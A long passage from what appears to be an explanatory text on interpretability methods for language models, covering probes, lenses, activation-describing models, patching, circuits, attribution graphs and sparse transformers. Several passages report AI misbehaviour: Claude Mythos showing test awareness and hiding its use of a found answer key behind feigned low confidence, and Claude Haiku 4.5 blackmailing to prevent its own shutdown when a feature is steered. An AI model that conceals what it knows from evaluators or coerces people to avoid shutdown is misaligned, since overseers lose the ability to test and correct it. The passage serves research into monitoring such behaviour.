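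A label can be useful even if it only partly describes a neuron. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Someone who only wants a warning that a text is about weapons can tolerate a detector that misses some cases.

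Showing that a model lacks something is much harder. An n-gram model's formula is enough to rule some things out. In a neural network, someone could read every labeled neuron, find none for deception, and still not know whether the ability to deceive is in the poles that no one has explained, in weak activations, or in a combination of neurons with labels that all sound harmless.

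## Probing studies of what neural language models represent

Researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, to test whether those activations contain a particular piece of information. A neuron's label describes when that neuron is active, but researchers can use a probe without first working out which neurons hold the information. The designer of a probe names the property in advance, whereas people name a sparse autoencoder's features after it has produced them.

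### Training a linear probe

After the opening "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" rather than "is" because the subject is "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To find out whether a transformer tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher first collects a few thousand similar openings and labels each one accordingly.

The researcher then runs the openings through the model and records the vector at one position after one layer, for example at "cabinet" after layer 10. The embedding of "cabinet" contains nothing about the earlier noun, so if the information is at that position, attention must have moved it there. At "keys", by contrast, the probe might succeed just by recognising the word.

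The next step is to train the probe on most of the openings, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. A linear probe is the same logistic regression as in the restaurant classifier, with activations in place of words:

P(plural) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is the logistic function. If the vector h had only three entries, 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0, and training had produced the weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 with b = −0.6, the sum would be 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.0. The probability of a plural subject would then be 0.73.

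Finally, the researcher tests the probe on the remaining openings, which should contain different nouns. A score of 90% means little if 90% of the subjects are singular, because a probe that always answered "singular" would do as well. If the probe does much better than one that always gives the most common answer, the vector at "cabinet" contains information about the subject in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

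### Syntax trees in ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. Linguists draw this as a dependency tree, in which every word except the topmost attaches to the word that governs it. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" attaches to "vanished", "to" attaches to "keys", and "cabinet" attaches to "to". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cabinet" is right next to "vanished" but three links away from it, while "keys" is four places before "vanished" but only one link away. A model that stored tree distances could therefore use them to match the verb with its subject.

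The structural probe consists of a single matrix B, which defines a new distance between the vectors of words i and j:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

In words, the probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. For each training sentence of n words, training adjusts B to minimise

(1 / n²) × Σ |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)²|, summing over all pairs of words.

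Squared distances suit trees because each link can have its own direction. Suppose that multiplying by B puts "keys" at (0, 0, 0), "vanished" at (1, 0, 0), "to" at (0, 1, 0) and "cabinet" at (0, 1, 1). The squared distance between "vanished" and "cabinet" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links between them, and the squared distances for the other five pairs also match their link counts. The ordinary distance between "vanished" and "cabinet" would be about 1.73.

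Hewitt and Manning tried this on two models from 2018: ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. Both use the words on either side of a position, unlike the model behind a chatbot. The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, and linguists had drawn a tree for each one. A program connected the words of each sentence using the links with the smallest total distance, as predicted by the probe. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the length of a vector, and this identified the topmost word.

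| Vectors | Correct links | Correct topmost word |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The important comparison is with the untrained layer. Training on text made a difference of 17 percentage points for ELMo, whereas sparse autoencoders had found features in random transformers that looked about as interpretable as those in trained ones. The information also takes up a small part of the vector. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers at each position, but the probe did no better when B had more than 64 or 128 rows.

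Neither model was trained on syntax trees. Still, about one link in six was wrong even for BERT, and the trees follow one particular grammatical theory. Hewitt and Manning say that a deep network would almost certainly have parsed the sentences better than their probe. They chose a weaker probe because they wanted a strict test of one claim about the geometry of the vectors, and success with a weaker probe is more informative.

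### Test awareness in a current model

Developers now probe for properties that matter to safety. In 2026, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Mythos behaved suspiciously well in tests that tempted it to cheat. Its researchers built a linear probe to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that the probe detected this between 8% and 17% of the time.

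The simplest way to build such a probe is to average the activations from many passages that involve the concept and measure how closely a new activation points in the same direction as the average. The result depends on which passages the researchers choose. If a model represents a concept differently in different contexts, the probe may find it in some and miss it in others.

The figure is also harder to check than a result about grammar. Anyone can see that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural, but researchers have no correct labels for whether a model has recognised a test. They know only which conversations were tests. The 8% to 17% range is therefore best read as an estimate from one instrument, although the model's answers alone might not have revealed the problem.

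### When the probe learns the task itself

The main objection to probing is that a high score may reflect what the probe learned from its labelled examples and reveal little about the language model. Activations often preserve much of the text, and a powerful probe could learn grammar from that text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the text, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

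Hewitt and Liang measure this with a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and use the same label wherever the word occurs. Their part-of-speech experiment has 45 tags, so "dog" might count as a preposition and "ran" as an adjective in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with English grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is

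selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In Hewitt and Liang's tests on vectors from ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and got 71.2% of the random labels right. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate at tagging, but it memorised arbitrary labels almost as well as it tagged real words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

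When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 neurons, accuracy hardly changed, at 97.2%, and selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it didn't reliably help. In a second experiment, probes had to identify which word governs which. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random one.

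Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about which layer of a language model better represents parts of speech. Tagging accuracy is higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but selectivity is higher for the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). This is probably because words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and recognising a word is usually enough to guess its part of speech.

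Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging. One known weakness, raised in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

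The other weakness of control tasks is that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model instead of a trained one. Low selectivity could therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the vectors make words especially easy to identify. Critics of control tasks proposed another criterion, based on how much information the vectors add, but *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that the two criteria have very similar errors when both use the same units. In practice, the choice between them may matter less than using some control.

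### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with a probability of 0.87 takes only about 0.2.

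The sender can transmit the labels in blocks and retrain the probe after each one. Suppose there are 1,000 labels for singular and plural subjects, and we compare two layers of a model. At both layers, the first 100 labels cost one bit each, because the probe hasn't learned anything yet. At layer 10, the next 400 cost 0.5 bits each and the last 500 cost 0.2, which gives

100 + 200 + 100 = 400 bits.

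At layer 3, the probe learns more slowly, and the middle 400 cost 0.9 bits each:

100 + 360 + 100 = 560 bits.

Both probes end up equally accurate, so their final accuracy wouldn't distinguish the layers. The description length does, because it includes the effort of learning. Another version adds the length of a description of the probe's parameters, so a probe that memorises thousands of words gets a longer total. Voita and Titov argue that this removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand, which Hewitt and Liang recommend.

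Either version measures how easily a probe can extract the property. This is more useful than testing whether extraction is possible, because a powerful enough probe can nearly always do it.

### Removing information to see whether the model uses it

A probe can easily extract a property that plays no part in the model's predictions. The vector at "cabinet" probably lets a probe determine that the word begins with "c", but this doesn't help the model choose between "is" and "are". Each layer adds to the running vector, so information can also remain there after the model has finished using it. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the property. For example, a probe for nouns may be detecting word frequency, because rare and common words differ in how often they are nouns.

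Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests for use by removing the information. Barez and colleagues give the calculation for a property with two values. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights w, then subtracts from every vector its component in the direction of w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) × w.

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and the squared length of w is 2, so the new vector is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). After this step, every vector's dot product with w is zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure to remove that direction too. They then run the rest of the model on the altered vectors. If it now gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", it was probably using the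 information they removed.

The result is less clear if deleting the information doesn't change the model's output, because the model may have a second copy or another way to get the answer. A change can also mislead, because the deleted directions may have carried something else that the model needed. Deleting the same number of random directions gives a rough idea of how much damage any deletion would do. Activation patching does the opposite of deletion by copying the information into the model from its processing of another text.

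In an experiment of this kind, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Mythos's representation of test awareness. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, but its tendencies to deceive, seek power or preserve itself changed little. The representation therefore seems to affect some behaviour. But as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* points out, no one knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's test awareness or all of it, so the true effect could be larger.

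### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A probe can only test for something its designer already thought of. Several other methods turn activations into words, which may reveal things nobody was looking for.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one and compares it with the model's stored vector for each token:

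scores = W × h,

where the rows of W are the stored vectors. Suppose "food" has the vector (1, 2) and "books" has (2, 0), and these are the only tokens. If the running vector is (1, 0.5) halfway through the model, both tokens score 2 and each gets a probability of 0.5. If it is (1, 2) at the end, "food" scores 5 and "books" scores 2, and the probability of "food" is 0.95. A reader could say that the later layers settled the choice. In a twelve-layer model that has read the sequence A B C A B, the lens may show C among the top 20 tokens at layer 6 and in first place only at the end.

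At the last layer, the lens gives exactly the model's output. It may be inaccurate at earlier layers, because the model may store information there in a form that only later layers convert into predictions. The lens ranks tokens for any vector, even a random one, so a plausible word at the top is not evidence that the model encoded it as a candidate prediction.

The tuned lens first adjusts the vector with a matrix A and a constant vector c, which it learns separately for each layer:

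scores = W × (A × h + c).

Training makes a tuned lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Researchers can check the lens on new text by measuring how closely the two agree. But a lens can score well on this check by predicting the outcome before the model has reached it. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower might first represent "France" and then use that to get "euro". A tuned lens could show "euro" while the model is still representing "France", which would hide the intermediate step.

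The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, is better suited to such steps. It estimates how a small change in an intermediate vector would affect the model's final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over many prompts. On the Eiffel Tower question, the lens shows "France", which is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model's answer changed to match, which is much better evidence than a plausible list of words. The lens shows only single tokens, so "photo" could mean a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism". It is also informative only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

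### Training a model to describe activations

A language model can produce whole sentences about an activation. In a method called Patchscopes, the researcher writes a prompt that repeats each of several words, such as "cat" and "cat", and ends with a question mark. The researcher then replaces the activation at the question mark with one from another text, and the model puts that activation into words. The model never learned to do this, though, and an unfamiliar activation in an unfamiliar place can distort the answer.

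LatentQA therefore trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the correct answer. For example, the researchers might instruct the original model to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris and record its activation at the end of the instruction. The question is how the assistant will write its replies, and the answer is that its tone will be self-assured and victorious. After training on many examples, the copy can answer questions about new activations. Activation oracles work similarly but learn from a more varied set of questions, which makes it harder for them to succeed by memorising superficial patterns.

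Researchers test these systems on new activations for which they know the answer. But a system can pass without using information about what the model computed, perhaps by reconstructing the original text from the activation and guessing the answer from that text. For example, if the text contains a request for hubris, any competent language model can predict a boastful reply. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common.

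An example from Claude Mythos shows why it is difficult to rule out that a description of a model's activations is invented. The model had come across the answers to a test while exploring its computer. A system that describes Mythos's activations wrote that too much confidence would look suspicious, and Mythos then gave the correct answer with low confidence. The match between description and behaviour is some evidence that the description was right. But a language model might also invent a motive of concealment, even if it knew only that someone had found an answer key.

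### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA needs questions with known answers, and no one has these for a model's unspoken reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the problem by training two copies of the model together. The first copy turns an activation h into a description in English, and the second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

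‖h − ĥ‖².

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't reconstruct the activation well. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, but uses sentences instead of a list of features. It needs no human labels.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to the descriptions, the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. They confirmed their case studies with independent methods. Auditing agents with access to the descriptions were also better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

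However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the first copy always writes "a letter from a banker" for text about law, and the second copy learns to turn that phrase into an activation for legal text. The reconstruction would be good even though the description is false. Both copies start out knowing English, which probably limits how often they give phrases new meanings like this, but false details are still common. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training.

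*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it accurately. In 40 conversations, another model compared the true description of an activation with descriptions of eight other activations, and it chose the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The descriptions therefore identify an activation extremely well but are poor evidence for any one claim about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

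*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that standard training makes descriptions of a model's activations more useful for predicting its behaviour, but also adds more unsupported details. Chen instead rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that fit it, because a single best guess loses information. For example, suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 three times in four and −2 or 2 the rest of the time. The best single guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so the standard reward scores them equally. In tests on three families of models, Chen's version kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false details.

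Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions on practical questions, such as whether a model had been influenced by a misleading hint or had made something up without saying so. They reduced false claims partly by using activations from several layers and positions. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse. A developer therefore can't use a falling reconstruction error as a sign that the descriptions are becoming more reliable.

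Anthropic has nevertheless made such tools part of its safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models into understandable parts and describing how they interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base its production monitors on the translation tools, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the motivation is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less in the output for people to monitor.

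This is progress in interpreting representations, with little progress in interpreting parameters. The model that writes the descriptions is itself a large network, and nobody can follow how it turns an activation into a sentence. Its descriptions are what Lipton calls post-hoc explanations, and further experiments are needed to test whether they are faithful.

### What there is to probe in an n-gram model

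After "The keys to the cabinet", a bigram model predicts the next word from "cabinet" alone, so a probe could only guess the subject from that word. A 5-gram model uses "keys to the cabinet", which visibly includes "keys", so no probe is needed to find it.

Hewitt and Liang's test can give a bigram model negative selectivity. We can write the model's state as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the current word. A linear probe then has separate weights for each word, so it can memorise any label, and all the grammatical information is in those weights. If every test word also occurred in the probe's training text, the probe scores 100% on the control task. On real parts of speech, it can only choose each word's most common tag. If 5% of the words in the text have a different tag, it scores 95%, and its selectivity is −5 points.

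Each row of a bigram model's table lists how likely every word is to follow a given word. Words of the same kind tend to have similar rows. For example, "the" and "my" both often precede nouns. A probe could therefore probably learn to recognise some parts of speech from the rows. But the bigram model never uses this similarity, because it looks up one row at a time. Finding out whether a transformer uses the information a probe extracts would take an experiment such as amnesic probing, and some doubt would remain.

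An n-gram model's representations are more interpretable than a transformer's because its definition lists everything it retains from the text, namely the last n − 1 words. Researchers have no such list for transformers, so they have to probe them, and each successful probe adds only one item. But the n-gram model's list is complete because the model retains so little, so studying it won't show how a system could keep track of a grammatical subject many words back.

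## Experiments that change a model's internals

Anyone who edits a count in a bigram table can calculate the effect without running the model. In the restaurant data, "want" occurs 927 times and is followed by "english" once. If that count is raised to 74, the row total becomes 1,000, so the probability of "english" after "want" rises from 0.001 to 0.074, and that of "to" falls from 0.66 to 0.61. "I want English food" becomes almost 70 times as probable, and only the row for "want" changes. With smoothing, the calculation would be longer but just as certain. A linear classifier is equally predictable. If the weight of "food" is lowered from 2.0 to 1.0, a message loses one point for each "food" it contains, and messages without the word keep their scores.

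Changing a number in a transformer affects the vectors that every later layer works on, so in practice researchers have to run the changed model to see what happens. They do this even for parts that already have labels, because neither a label nor a successful probe shows what the rest of the model does with the information.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation disables part of a model to see what changes. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual value, so researchers often substitute its average over many texts. This keeps what is constant in the output and removes what varies between texts. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model produces on a different text. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, at a chosen strength.

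To see how patching works, take the two openings "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", which differ in one token. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is", so a positive score favours "are". Suppose two attention heads and the rest of the model contribute these amounts (the numbers are invented):

| Opening | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Score |
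|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "The key to the cabinet" | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

The model gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is" after "keys", because e³ is about 20. The researcher then runs the "keys" opening again but replaces head A's output with its output from the "key" opening. The score becomes −2.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1.0, so "is" is now more probable than "are". The patch moves the score by 4.0 of the 5.0 points that separate the two openings, so head A accounts for 80% of the difference. Patching head B instead gives 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, a change of 1.0 point, or 20% of the difference.

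In ablation, the researcher replaces head A's output with its average, which is 0 if singular and plural subjects are equally common. This gives the "keys" opening a score of 1.0, so "are" is still the more likely verb, but by a smaller margin. To steer the model, the researcher could add the difference between head A's two outputs while the model processes the "key" opening, which would raise the score from −2.0 to 2.0.

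The shares add up to 100% here only because each part contributes independently. In a real model, changing head A also changes what later heads compute. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching one may have no effect, even though the model uses both.

Such experiments need controls because almost any large change will disturb a network. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) compare the effect of ablating each set of heads with that of ablating random heads from the same layers. When they steer, they use only as much of a direction as the model itself does, and compare the result with that of steering with a random direction of the same length.

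### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head makes B more probable as the next token. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zelda Finch and later mentions "Zelda" again, and that each name is a single token. Two attention heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. At "Finch", a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds the information "the last token was Zelda" to the vector at "Finch".
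2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Zelda". The key at "Finch" now matches.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which raises the probability of "Finch".

If the query's score is 6 at "Finch" and 0 at nine other positions, softmax gives "Finch" a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or 98%. A bigram model would predict the word that most often followed "Zelda" in its training text. The induction head predicts the word that followed "Zelda" earlier in the current text, so it also works for names that never occurred together in training.

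Ablation supports this account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences that they could predict only by learning the pattern from the context. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance, so it had some other way to find part of the pattern. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

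Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued much more broadly that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters. One piece of evidence is that induction heads and in-context learning emerge together during training. This is weaker than evidence from ablation, because both could depend on some third development. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) adds that manipulating induction heads also changes how well models learn from context.

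Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, partly explain when induction heads emerge during training. For a simplified task and a modified transformer, they proved that training moves the parameters within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The time until the head emerges grows roughly with the square of the context length. This provides a little of what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, but for a network far simpler than any chatbot.

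Induction heads can also match a kind of sentence instead of a token. Gao and Gao gave three models with three to four billion parameters a list of up to twelve sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant events, and then a new sentence to label. They found that about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence to the vector at its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety induction heads in later layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence's and copy them.

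Gao and Gao used patching to find where the class is stored. When they replaced one example sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, the score of the correct answer fell by 2.87, measured as in the cabinet example. Patching only the keys at the label tokens, in nine layers, reproduced 2.35 of this drop. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the score by only 0.08, so the class matters at the label rather than the particular sentence.

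Few of these heads matter much individually. None directly adds more than 0.2 to the score, and ablating six of the heads that write the class did no more harm than ablating six random ones. Gao and Gao can describe the algorithm clearly, but groups of heads, rather than individual ones, carry out its steps.

### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, picks the next name in a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the correct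 name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) was higher by 3.56 on average.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, in which a researcher replaces a head's output only along the routes to chosen later parts and leaves the other routes alone. The replacement outputs came from similar sentences with three unrelated names. They identified 26 heads that carry out most of a simple algorithm:

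1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Inhibition heads pass this on to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some heads in the circuit are induction heads, but here they help to signal that a name is repeated, which would have been hard to predict from their usual function. Two other heads lower the probability of the right name, which may reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

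Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(S) the average score when the output of every part outside the set S is replaced by its average.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit alone reached 87% of the model's score.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should do the same damage to both:

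|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.

This matters when a model has two routes to the same answer. A circuit that includes only one route can be perfectly faithful, but if that route is removed, the circuit fails while the model still reaches the answer by the other. Wang and colleagues found small differences when they chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time, but when they searched for the worst K, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire score.

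**Minimality** asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large.

Every head passed with an effect of at least 1% of the model's score, which is a low bar.

The failure on completeness was partly foreseeable. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over. An experimenter who tested the name movers only by ablation would have concluded that they hardly matter.

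Wang and colleagues used this account to predict a weakness. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by excluding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave an error rate of only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they hadn't worked out what the neuron layers contribute.

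### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues treated a whole attention head as one part, but a head can do many things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, describes a method that traces connections between individual features. It uses a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a neuron layer's output from its input instead of copying activations. The transcoder makes this prediction through features that are mostly inactive. In the paper's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a replacement model with more readable parts.

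For a particular prompt, they then make two adjustments. They add error terms that correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and they keep the attention patterns fixed at the values from the original model. Up to the last step, in which a feature either activates or doesn't, the input to each feature is now a plain sum:

input to feature t = Σ (activation of feature s × weight from s to t),

where the sum also includes the error terms and the prompt's tokens. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. For one prompt, it explains each feature much as a list of word weights explains the restaurant classifier's score, but what it explains is the replacement model.

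Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They prompted it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

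The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the two-step account predicts this answer, while a damaged model could have produced almost anything.

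Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The cases they published are ones where the method worked.

The replacement also differs considerably from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer model without the error terms, using prompts that the model answered correctly but not very confidently. The best replacement chose the same top token as the original half of the time. Its reconstruction of the neuron layers had an error of about 11.5%, and the error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%, even with 30 million features in the replacement. The error terms make the outputs match exactly by adding whatever the replacement missed, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the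 same way.

A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare the results. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially in later layers. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another, which is most of the explanation for an induction head.

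Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares circuit tracing with an earlier analysis. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder found features for large numbers, but some of the most influential ones promoted the same years whatever the starting year was, so they don't implement a comparison. Two methods can thus give different accounts of the same behaviour in the same model.

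### Features that steer and features that only activate

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which presents preliminary results, reports that features with nearly identical labels can have quite different effects. It describes two features that are both active on the word "green" when a model is asked for the colour of grass. The texts that activate them look similar, and both features directly promote words related to green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

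The researchers could distinguish the two features by the later features each connects to. The one that seemed inactive connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green while suppressing that feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

They repeated the comparison on ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, with a score of 0 if it always put the right one first and an average of 0.5 expected from random guessing. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.355 when also given the tokens the feature promotes and the later features it connects to. So activating texts are barely better than guessing for identifying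 which of several similar features matters, and adding promoted tokens and connections helps only modestly.

In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 can prevent its own shutdown by blackmail, but it usually refuses. When researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Someone monitoring one of the others could have labeled it accurately and still had no useful warning of the blackmail.

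### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

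They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. To close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, one model needs only 12 nodes (mostly neurons and vector entries) and 9 connections, and a person can follow every number in this circuit. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

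A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. To work around this, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the activations for quotation-mark type in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model also switched marks. They call these results preliminary.

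Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a meaning. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters around words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the prediction loss by 0.010, and restoring it at those places leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the effect on new text, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%.

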